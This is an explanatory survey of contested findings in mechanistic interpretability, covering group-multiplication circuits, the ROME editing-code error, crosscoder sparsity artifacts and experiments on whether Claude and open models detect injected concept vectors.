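In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that networks with one hidden layer use the matrix method. Outsiders later revised this claim, although Nanda had himself been the one to correct the claim about Othello-GPT. In the team's main S₅ network, two patterns that the method predicts explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. The input weights consisted almost entirely of entries from the matching matrices. In the largest set of neurons, only 11% of the variance corresponded to the matrix of the combination, but removing that part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, whereas removing the rest did no harm. Networks trained on six other groups also fitted the account, although different random starts led to different representations.

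In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this setup and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, and found that a neuron's input from each permutation took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup, with almost no variation within a coset for most neurons.

They then re-examined the earlier evidence and proved that the output pattern also arises if a network counts the cosets that the correct answer and a candidate share. The damage from removing the important weights fitted either account. They found no sign that the networks looked up matrices or multiplied them, except in the one-dimensional case, where the "matrix" is just +1 or −1. When they replaced the neurons' function max(0, x) with |x|, the loss fell and accuracy stayed at 100%. The matrix account did not explain this,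 but the coset account did. If the neurons test whether two values are equal, |vᵢ − vⱼ| does in one neuron what otherwise takes two. They discussed the project with Chughtai and thank Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

### An account that contains both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed how the same weights could look like matrix entries to one team and like cosets to the other. The triangle makes this easy to see. Place one corner at the top and measure how far to the left or right each corner lies. The three positions are proportional to −2, 0 and 2, the values used in the coset test above. Now let b be the vector to the corner for seat 1 and a the horizontal direction. A permutation x moves that corner to ρ(x)b, whose horizontal position is

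a·ρ(x)b

This number depends only on where x sends seat 1, so it is constant on each coset. It is also a weighted sum of the entries of the matrix ρ(x).

Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors that the matrices merely rearrange, like the triangle's corners, a ρ-set. They proved that a neuron's input has both of the earlier properties exactly when it has this form. They also worked out how the neurons fit together. If y is the first permutation and x the second, one circuit gives candidate z the score

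−Σ (b·ρ(z)b′) max(0, b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′)

where the sum runs over all pairs b, b′ from the ρ-set. The neuron for a pair is silent if the combination moves b′ to b. When it is active, it lowers the scores of candidates that would do so.

The earlier accounts were less detailed, since the matrix account did not explain the step inside the neurons and the coset account allowed many possible values for the weights. The new account also explains why networks in the first paper learned one four-dimensional representation of S₅ far more often than another of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the more common representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the former and 100 for the latter.

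### Grading an explanation by what it can prove

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Its premise is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without running every input. The proof has three steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
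2. For each input, find a lower limit on the margin by which its correct answer beats the alternatives.
3. Find an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones in a way that reduces this margin.

If the margin is at least 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must get that input right. If the difference could be as large as 6, the proof doesn't show whether the network gets that input right. The network's accuracy is at least the share of inputs that pass this test.

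They tried this on 100 networks trained on S₅. Running all 14,400 pairs of permutations took 2.2 seconds per network on average and showed that their accuracy was essentially perfect. The ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Many of those departed from the account, for example because they lacked neurons for some of the pairs. The coset proof guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

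Wu and colleagues say that a guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation. The proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves open, and they chose how to turn the coset account into a proof, rather than the team that proposed it. Their other check is more damaging to the account. They repeated the earlier team's interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results still seemed to support it, so those interventions had been weak evidence for the account.

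Later work reinterpreted the evidence for matrices, first as a sign of cosets and then as one aspect of a structure that has both properties. It also narrowed the coset claim from a complete mechanism to a correct but partial description of the neurons. The unified account is well supported for only about half of the networks, and proofs of this kind have so far worked only on very small ones. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that small, unstructured errors add up and weaken the guarantee.

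More recent theory supports part of the unified account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that each neuron in a similar network almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, with weights essentially of the form a·ρ(x)b. Their neurons square their input instead of using max(0, x), and the theorem does not establish that b belongs to a ρ-set, the property that produces cosets. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists which representations a network will learn as an open problem.

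Research on modular addition, or addition around a clock face, followed a similar course. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) distinguished two algorithms, one that multiplies the representations of the two inputs and one that averages them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) described both as versions of one algorithm that uses approximate cosets.

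### How many explanations can fit one network?

The rival accounts of group multiplication turned out to be compatible, but rival explanations need not be. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can calculate this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

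The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to each circuit's neurons. The team also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm required. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number.

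These totals overstate the disagreement because they count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons implement the same algorithm. XOR also has just four inputs, apart from added noise, so there is little evidence to distinguish the candidates. But two different algorithms passed a demanding causal test perfectly, so passing it does not show that an explanation is unique.

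Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to accept multiple explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. They place the defence of DAS, the method for finding directions to patch, in this category. Another is to adopt stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. The accuracy proofs are strict in a similar way, since anything unexplained weakens the guarantee. Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject a rival. They also suggest requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

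Something similar happens in language models. Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from a model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) built comparable groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each. The full group reversed the model's preference on 28 riddles. On 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it alone. So a group of neurons that changes an answer isn't necessarily the only one responsible for it.

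Whether these alternatives matter depends on whether they do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that they often do. It reports 75 circuits for copying a sequence, found using prompts that varied in how common their words were. The circuits looked different but worked about equally well on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

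Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that this holds more widely. He varied the analysis instead of the words, searching for circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published analysis choices. About half produced a usable circuit. A typical pair of these circuits shared only 4% of its connections, and the circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated. Of the two most common conclusions, one attributed the task to the early layers and the other to the late layers. Some of this disagreement came from comparing large circuits with small ones, but among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed in which layers mattered most.

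The two results are compatible, since different prompts may yield interchangeable samples of one mechanism, while a different ablation or score can change what the circuit has to do. Each study covers only one or two simple tasks in fairly small models, so it is unclear which is more common.

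## Reading the code and the training objective: ROME and crosscoders

Rival explanations usually start from the same measurements, but a coding error or a side effect of the training objective can produce a finding that has little to do with the network. Readers seldom check for these problems, and the paper may not provide its code.

### ROME's update formula

ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, treats one matrix in an MLP as a memory that turns keys into values. This matrix, W, is the second of the MLP's two, so the key is what the first half of the MLP produces and the value is the MLP's output. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME replaces W with

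Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- k\* is the key for the subject, "Space Needle", at its last token. Because this key depends on the words before it, ROME puts various short random texts in front of the subject and averages the results.
- v\* is the new value, which makes the model answer "Paris".
- Wk\* is the value that the unedited matrix gives, so v\* − Wk\* is the change that the edit has to make.
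- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary Wikipedia text. It records which directions are common among keys, and multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the edit away from them so that it disturbs other memories as little as possible.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the denominator is a single number.

For an input with key k, the edit changes the MLP's output by

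(v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

If k is k\*, the fraction equals 1 and the output becomes exactly v\*. For most other subjects it should be close to 0.

### What the released code computed

People who used ROME for many edits in a row found that a model could suddenly break down, in some cases repeating one word endlessly. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reported that one edit was enough to cause a collapse in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. It counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose above 1,000.

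Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for the cause in ROME's derivation and found none, so they turned to the code. Let k̄ be the key averaged over random prefixes, and kᵘ the key from the bare prompt with no prefix. The paper uses k̄ throughout, but the code added

(v\* − Wkᵘ)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀkᵘ)

This version still passes the obvious test. Applied to kᵘ, the edited matrix gives exactly v\*, so the model gives the new answer to the bare prompt. What it does to k̄ depends on how similar the two keys are, and nothing keeps the denominator away from zero. An invented example with two-dimensional keys shows the effect, with k̄ = (2, 1) and C left out for simplicity:

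| Bare key kᵘ | Denominator | Size of the change at k̄ (1 is intended) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), identical | 5 | 1 |
| (2.1, 0.9), similar | 5.1 | 0.98 |
| (−0.49, 1), very different | 0.02 | 250 |

In *The Fall of ROME*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same mismatch. The denominator averaged 0.04 in edits that made GPT-2 XL collapse, compared with 9.60 in normal edits. For GPT-J, the averages were 0.04 and 12.78. The numerators differed much less.

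Yang and colleagues also worked out why only certain facts caused collapse. In nearly all the collapse cases for these two models, the subject was a single token at the very start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and its activations in the edited layer differ greatly from those of later tokens. Adding a prefix means the subject is no longer first, so the keys computed with and without the prefix are far apart. Llama-2 adds a special marker at the start of every text, which prevented collapse on these subjects. When they removed the marker, Llama-2 collapsed too. They could not explain why 21 facts made Llama-2 collapse with the marker in place.

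The error was easy to miss because it did little harm on average. GPT-2 XL collapsed on 77 CounterFact statements, about one in 285. Meng's team had also tried ROME without prefixes, which should remove the mismatch, but the average score fell from 89.2 to 86.1. A long series of edits, however, is almost certain to include a rare failure. If the same facts cause collapse whenever they are edited, a random series of CounterFact edits has about an even chance of reaching one within 200 edits.

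### Before and after the correction

Gupta and colleagues wrote two consistent versions, r-ROME, which uses k̄ everywhere as the paper intended, and p-ROME, which uses kᵘ everywhere. They tested them on 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first applying each edit to a fresh copy of the model and then making all the edits to one copy in sequence:

| | New answer preferred | Also when rephrased | Other facts intact | Combined score |
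|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate edits** | | | | |
| Released code | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
| r-ROME | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 91.4 |
| **Edits in sequence** | | | | |
| Released code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

Each score counts how often the model prefers one of two answers, so even a ruined model might score about 50. After 5,000 edits with the released code, GPT-J scored not far above that. r-ROME avoided the collapse, but it still damaged the model's knowledge of other facts as the edits accumulated. Gupta and colleagues regard this gradual decline as a limitation of ROME itself.

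Yang and colleagues tested the same correction on the facts known to cause collapse. With the released code, the highest perplexity after one of these edits to GPT-2 XL was about 26,000. With consistent keys it was 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model. But only 5% of the corrected edits took effect, because the corrected formula guarantees the new value at k̄, while the test uses the bare prompt, whose key is very different. When they put random text in front of the test prompts, all of the edits worked, though only 17% carried over to paraphrases.

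### Which conclusions depended on the faulty code

The correction overturned the conclusion that ROME, as a method, cannot edit certain facts without destroying the model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* correctly described what the released program did, but the collapses it reported after single edits were not evidence about the published formula. Both teams that found the error had a stake in the correction, because members of each had earlier reported the collapses as a danger of model editing. Their finding that many edits gradually degrade a model does not depend on the error.

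The original claims about where GPT stores facts are hardly affected either. They were based on separate edits, and the correction changed the combined score for such edits on GPT-2 XL only from 89.4 to 89.2. The later finding that causal tracing does not predict the best layer to edit probably still holds too, because the faulty code rarely stopped an edit from taking effect.

Correcting papers is easier than correcting the software that people use. In a GitHub request titled *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Akshat Gupta asked the maintainers of EasyEdit, a popular editing library, to adopt r-ROME. They agreed at once but postponed the work until after a conference deadline, even though Gupta's team had submitted the code. In August 2026, the front page of the original repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, still had no notice of the error.

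Researchers still rely on such libraries. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing methods can change a model's moral judgements, ran ROME on GPT-2 XL with EasyEdit's default layer. Readers need to know which version of ROME the library contained to interpret results like these. The *CounterMoral* team also tried MEND, another editing method, but dropped it after unexpectedly poor results, which they thought probably came from an implementation error in their library.

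### Crosscoders and latents that belong to one model

In the case of crosscoders, the program did what its designers intended, and the problem was in the objective. Chat models start as base models, which only continue text, and developers then fine-tune them to hold conversations. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that researchers train on both models at once to find out what fine-tuning changed. Each latent has one value zⱼ, which both models share, and a separate direction for each model:

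h(base) ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ(base) and h(chat) ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ(chat)

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

λ Σⱼ zⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

This is called an L1 penalty. It includes the lengths of the directions, so the crosscoder can reduce the penalty by shortening a direction that one of the models makes little use of. If dⱼ(base) shrinks to zero, the latent seems to exist only in the chat model.

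In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each latent's two directions, the latents fell into three clear groups. Most were shared, and between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model. This suggested that a crosscoder could list concepts that a model had gained or lost in fine-tuning, which would be useful for safety audits.

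The Anthropic team presented this as preliminary work, comparable to results shown at a lab meeting. They said they had picked their examples of exclusive latents by hand and could not easily interpret most of the others.

### Two ways a shared concept can look exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined the penalty and found two ways it could mislabel a latent. None of them had worked on the Anthropic note, though one, Neel Nanda, had commented on it.

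They call the first problem complete shrinkage. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can push its base direction all the way to zero. Suppose that a latent has the value 1 whenever a concept is present, and that the concept has strength s in one of the models. The crosscoder chooses the length d that minimises

(s − d)² + λd

The best choice is d = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets lengths of 0.8 and 0. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's 0.15 ends up in the reconstruction error.

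In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model, but with other latents. If a concept is equally strong in both models, a single shared latent with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together also incur a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. The objective therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, which is the correct description.

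This equal treatment results from a deliberate choice. Lindsey and colleagues considered a penalty based on the combined length √(‖dⱼ(base)‖² + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖²), but recommended it only where finding model-specific latents was unimportant. Under that version, the penalty would be √2, or about 1.41, for the shared latent and still 2 for the separate pair. They chose the other version because it was better at finding model-specific latents, but it doesn't penalize the separate pair more than the shared latent.

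### Measuring the artifacts

To find out whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues used a test they call latent scaling. They take the latent's contribution in the chat model, zⱼdⱼ(chat), and find the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations, by minimising

Σₓ ‖β zⱼ(x)dⱼ(chat) − h(base)(x)‖²

over many texts x. They do the same for the chat model's activations and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is about equally present in both.

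Repeating the test on parts of the activations shows which artifact is responsible. Under complete shrinkage, the concept appears in the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. In the example above, the errors are 0.15 for the base model and 0.2 for the chat model, a ratio of 0.75. Under latent decoupling, the concept appears in the base model's reconstruction. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as truly chat-specific if the ratio was below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but the team also compared the crosscoders across a range of other values.

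They trained a crosscoder with the L1 penalty on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They classified 3,176 latents as chat-only based on the lengths of the latents' directions, but most of these failed the test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of latents known to be shared, and some had error ratios up to about 0.5. The team also found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction, as expected from latent decoupling.

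They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of texts. BatchTopK does not push the directions towards zero length, and it discourages splitting a shared concept in two, because that would use two of the limited places instead of one. This crosscoder found fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed the test. The team compared the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 most chat-specific latents from the new one, ranked by length, and the new one had more genuine cases at every cut-off.

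Both results come from the same kind of test, so it was important to check them independently against the model's behaviour. The team added sets of chat latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the real chat model's. They split each group of 3,176 latents in half by the lengths of their directions. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the supposedly more chat-specific half did no better than the other. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling did identify the ones that mattered.

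When the team used all the latents, the two crosscoders captured about the same amount of the difference between the models, 78% over those first tokens. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured most of what fine-tuning changed, but its labels were wrong, and a researcher who trusted them would have studied many of the wrong latents.

After the correction, direction lengths no longer count as evidence that a latent from an L1 crosscoder is exclusive to one model, but this does not show that fine-tuning adds nothing new. The chat-only latents found with BatchTopK include ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request that the model refuses. Even these may not be new concepts, since a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that has become active on different texts. Minder and colleagues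 found similar artifacts in Llama 3 and in models trained by reinforcement learning, but they studied only small models.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an informal Anthropic update by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken, Lindsey and colleagues, reports the puzzling finding that exclusive latents tend to be active on many tokens and to have several unrelated meanings. This agrees with the original remark that most were hard to interpret. The artifacts may partly explain the difficulty, because in Gemma the L1 latents most affected by them also had the lowest auto-interpretability scores.

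### Why the two errors need different checks

Reimplementing ROME from the paper's formula would have produced code that did not cause the collapse, and comparing it with the released code would have pointed to the error. Rerunning the released code would only have reproduced the collapse. Reimplementing crosscoders from their description would not expose their artifacts, because a faithful copy has the same training objective and so produces the same artifacts. Minder and colleagues found these artifacts in L1 crosscoders that another group had trained independently.

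ROME's published derivation was sound on this point, and the correction made the code match it. The crosscoder's error was in the published objective, so correcting it meant changing the method. Any reader could have worked out from the note that the penalty might mislabel latents, but measuring how often it did required a crosscoder and both of the models it compared. Neither version of Claude 3 Sonnet was public, so we cannot infer from the counts on Gemma how many of the thousands of exclusive latents in Claude were genuine.

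## Substituting an open model: claims about introspection in Claude

Because Claude's weights are not public, outsiders have to test claims about its internals on an open model, as Ronge and colleagues did with Anthropic's SAE results. If the open model behaves the same way, the finding probably applies to other models too. If it doesn't, either the claim is wrong or the two models differ, and outsiders can't easily tell which. This problem has shaped the debate over whether Claude can notice changes to its own activations.

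### Concept injection in Claude

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey asked whether models can report on their internal states. Asking the models is not enough, because they could imitate the many descriptions of inner life in their training text. Lindsey therefore changed their activations, so that their reports could be checked against a known change.

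To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. In a second prompt, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey steered Claude by adding a multiple of the "bread" vector to its activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.

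Another Claude model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it met four criteria:

- It claimed to detect an injected thought.
- It named the right concept.
- It reported the detection before mentioning the concept.
- It was coherent.

The third criterion excludes cases in which the model starts talking about bread and then infers from its own words that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four criteria in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. The production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

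Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness is stricter than the scored criteria. The report must come from an internal representation of the state, such as "a thought about love", and not just from a tendency to say "love". Lindsey does not show this directly and calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". The results also gave some reason to doubt the model's naming of concepts. When Lindsey injected reversed concept vectors, Opus 4.1 detected them about as often as ordinary ones, but the words it named had no clear pattern. Lindsey suspected that the model had made them up, although the detection could still be genuine.

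### Two runs on the same open model

Llama-3.1-405B, the largest open Llama model, is a natural substitute for Claude. An independent researcher tried the experiment on it and had no successes. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from something in Anthropic's post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that the same model often reported injections:

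| | Independent researcher | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2 | 821 |
| Layers | 84, with extra checks at 70, 90 and 100 | Eight, from 20 to 90 |
| Injection trials | 400 | 26,272 |
| Injection reported | No full successes | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer |
| Injection reported and concept named | 0% under all four criteria | 0.7% to 12.9%, depending on the layer |
| False positives | 0 of 80 | 0 of 50 |

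The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. The independent researcher followed Lindsey and injected two-thirds of the way through the model, at layer 84 of 126. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through, and their worst at layers 70 and 80. If the true success rate at layer 84 was 0.7%, 400 independent trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time. The chance is higher when the trials use only two concepts, because some concepts are much easier to detect than others. To make the run affordable, the researcher also compressed the model's weights, which may have disturbed its activations. The null result is therefore weak evidence that Llama lacks the ability.

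We also cannot compare Llama's 12.9% directly with Claude's 20%. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent replies out of their totals, while Lindsey counted them as failures. Lederman and Mahowald also averaged over several injection strengths instead of reporting the result at the best one, and did not require the model to report an injection before naming the concept.

### Noticing without naming

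Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. In Qwen3-235B, the other model they studied, 75% of the 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should tend to be related to it.

They then tried to change naming and detection separately. Qwen normally acknowledges the instructions early in the conversation with "Ok". When they replaced that reply with the name of the concept, such as "Bread", Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Correct names also tended to appear later in Qwen's replies than wrong ones, in some conditions after about 43 words instead of 12. This would fit with the model first making a default guess and the injected vector,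 still active, gradually pushing it towards the right word.

In another test, they stopped injecting at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept less often when the injection had been in a later layer. Mentions did not drop significantly at layers 20 to 40, so this test supports their account only at some layers.

The evidence for detection is also weaker than the absence of false positives suggests. At many layers, an injected model was just as likely to report an injection in *another* model, about which it had no evidence, as in itself. At layer 30, where Qwen's detection rate was highest, a strong injection led it to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It also answered "yes" 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Both rates were still below the rate at which it reported injected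 thoughts at those settings.

Lederman and Mahowald first took the gap between the model's reports about itself and its reports about another model as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. They later lost confidence in this reading because the prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they asked the model about itself with an equally long prompt, its detection rate in the early layers also fell.

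Their results suggest another explanation for Claude's successes. Claude might notice a disturbance, report it, and then name the right concept because the vector is still pushing it towards that word. Lindsey's third criterion does not rule this out, because it requires only that Claude report the disturbance before naming the concept.

### What a "yes" shows

The online post *Introspection or entropy?* offers a more sceptical explanation, in which the model need not notice anything. It tested 14 open models from five families and measured the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no". Injection tended to move this difference towards zero, making the model less certain of whatever answer it would have given. A confident "no" therefore became less confident, and sometimes changed to a "yes".

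An injection could also make "yes" more likely on unrelated questions without changing many answers. Suppose it raises the logit for "yes" by 4 relative to "no". If the "yes" logit started 10 below the "no" logit, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, which few experiments would detect. If it started 4 below, the probability rises from 1.8% to 50%. Lindsey's control counted "yes" answers, so it could have missed a shift as small as the first.

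The author compared the shift on the question about injected thoughts with the shift on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The two shifts were almost equal when averaged over the 14 models, but they differed greatly in some models. The shift was much larger for injected thoughts in Qwen-1.7B, and much larger for factual questions in OLMo-7B.

A second experiment, the mismatch test, is more informative. The author injected the vector for one concept, such as "masquerades", and asked the model whether it detected a thought about another, such as "oceans". If the model could identify the injected concept, it should be more likely to answer "yes" when the two concepts match. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference. This is consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detection does not depend on the content of the injection.

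Studies disagree about whether injection makes models more likely to answer "yes" in general. Lederman and Mahowald found that, at most layers, injection did not raise the probability of "yes" relative to "no" on control questions. In trials where the models went on to deny an injection, the same ratio was far above normal in the middle layers. A general loss of confidence would not explain this contrast. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) did find a general shift towards "yes" in small open models, but acknowledges that it may not arise in a model as large as Claude Opus 4.

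Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models may detect something but question what it is. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with an unusual internal state involved an injection, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. They added trials without injections in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Claude's pattern in the original test, but they often labelled these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, both models still failed to distinguish prompt manipulation from injections.

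Whether detecting an oddity counts as introspection depends on the definition. Singh and colleagues use the word only for a process that represents the model's states as the model's own. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, also count detecting an internal change, if the model's report depends on that detection and does not merely translate the change into an answer.

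### Evidence for a hidden ability

Researchers can rule out the simplest explanations by removing the vector before asking the question. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in *Latent Introspection* (2026). They injected a concept while the model processed the prewritten first part of a conversation, then switched the injection off and asked the model about it. Later tokens could still attend to the altered activations of earlier ones, but the vector was no longer pushing the model towards the concept as it answered.

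With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a text explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The team also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. With the best prompt, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the right answer, out of a possible log₂ 9 = 3.17, which is roughly enough to narrow nine options to three. The model identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread". A member of the team cited this test in reply to *Introspection or entropy?*, which had kept the injection on while the model answered.

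Even so, the right concept may have persisted in the activations without the model recognising it as an injection. Lederman and Mahowald raise this objection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it. Their findings also depended heavily on the prompt. The text about transformers improved accuracy in two Qwen models but reduced it in Llama-3.3-70B, from 75% to 38%. A researcher who tried only one prompt could have reached the opposite conclusion about either family.

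Lindsey also co-authored *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied open models. The team found that Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives under several prompts. Base models could not tell injection trials from controls, which Lindsey had also found with Claude. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, the ability was absent after the stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It appeared after the next stage, preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers.

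Macar and colleagues also traced a mechanism for detection in Gemma. Some features in the layers after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later "gate" features that otherwise produce the answer "no". Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Ordinary tests may therefore understate what a model can detect.

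They considered whether some concept vectors happen to point towards "yes". If so, reversing such a vector should push the model towards "no". But for 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tested, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection in both directions. This counts against a simple "yes" direction, but less clearly against the account in *Introspection or entropy?*, since any disturbance might weaken a confident "no". The gate mechanism also weakens a default "no", so it matters how specific the mechanism is to questions about the model's own state. The claims about hands and cows suggest that it is only partly specific to them.

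### Conflicting results on smaller models

More recent experiments on small models have not settled the question. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) ran over 78,000 measurements on eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. In the main test, the models' reports separated real interventions from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Linear probes on the activations of two models detected the intervention with 75% and 96% accuracy, so the information was present in those activations. A model fine-tuned to report such interventions was almost perfect on the same test, so the test could have detected the ability.

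Zou and colleagues got a positive result on three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or not at all, and asked the model which token was affected. Average accuracy on injected trials was between 44% and 66%, compared with 10% for guessing. The models could not locate random directions of the same size. But Zou and colleagues had tuned the layer and strength for each model and kept only the 300 concepts that were easiest to locate. Their result shows that small models can report some injections under favourable conditions, while Ferrara's suggests that they usually do not. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that injecting "pain" states produced no more reports of them than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

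Training can also create the ability to report injected concepts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to do this, including for concepts it had not seen in training. The result does not show that a larger model does so without such training.

### What the open models can tell us about Claude

These results could mean that the claim about Claude is false, that it is true only of Claude, or that the experiments measure different things.

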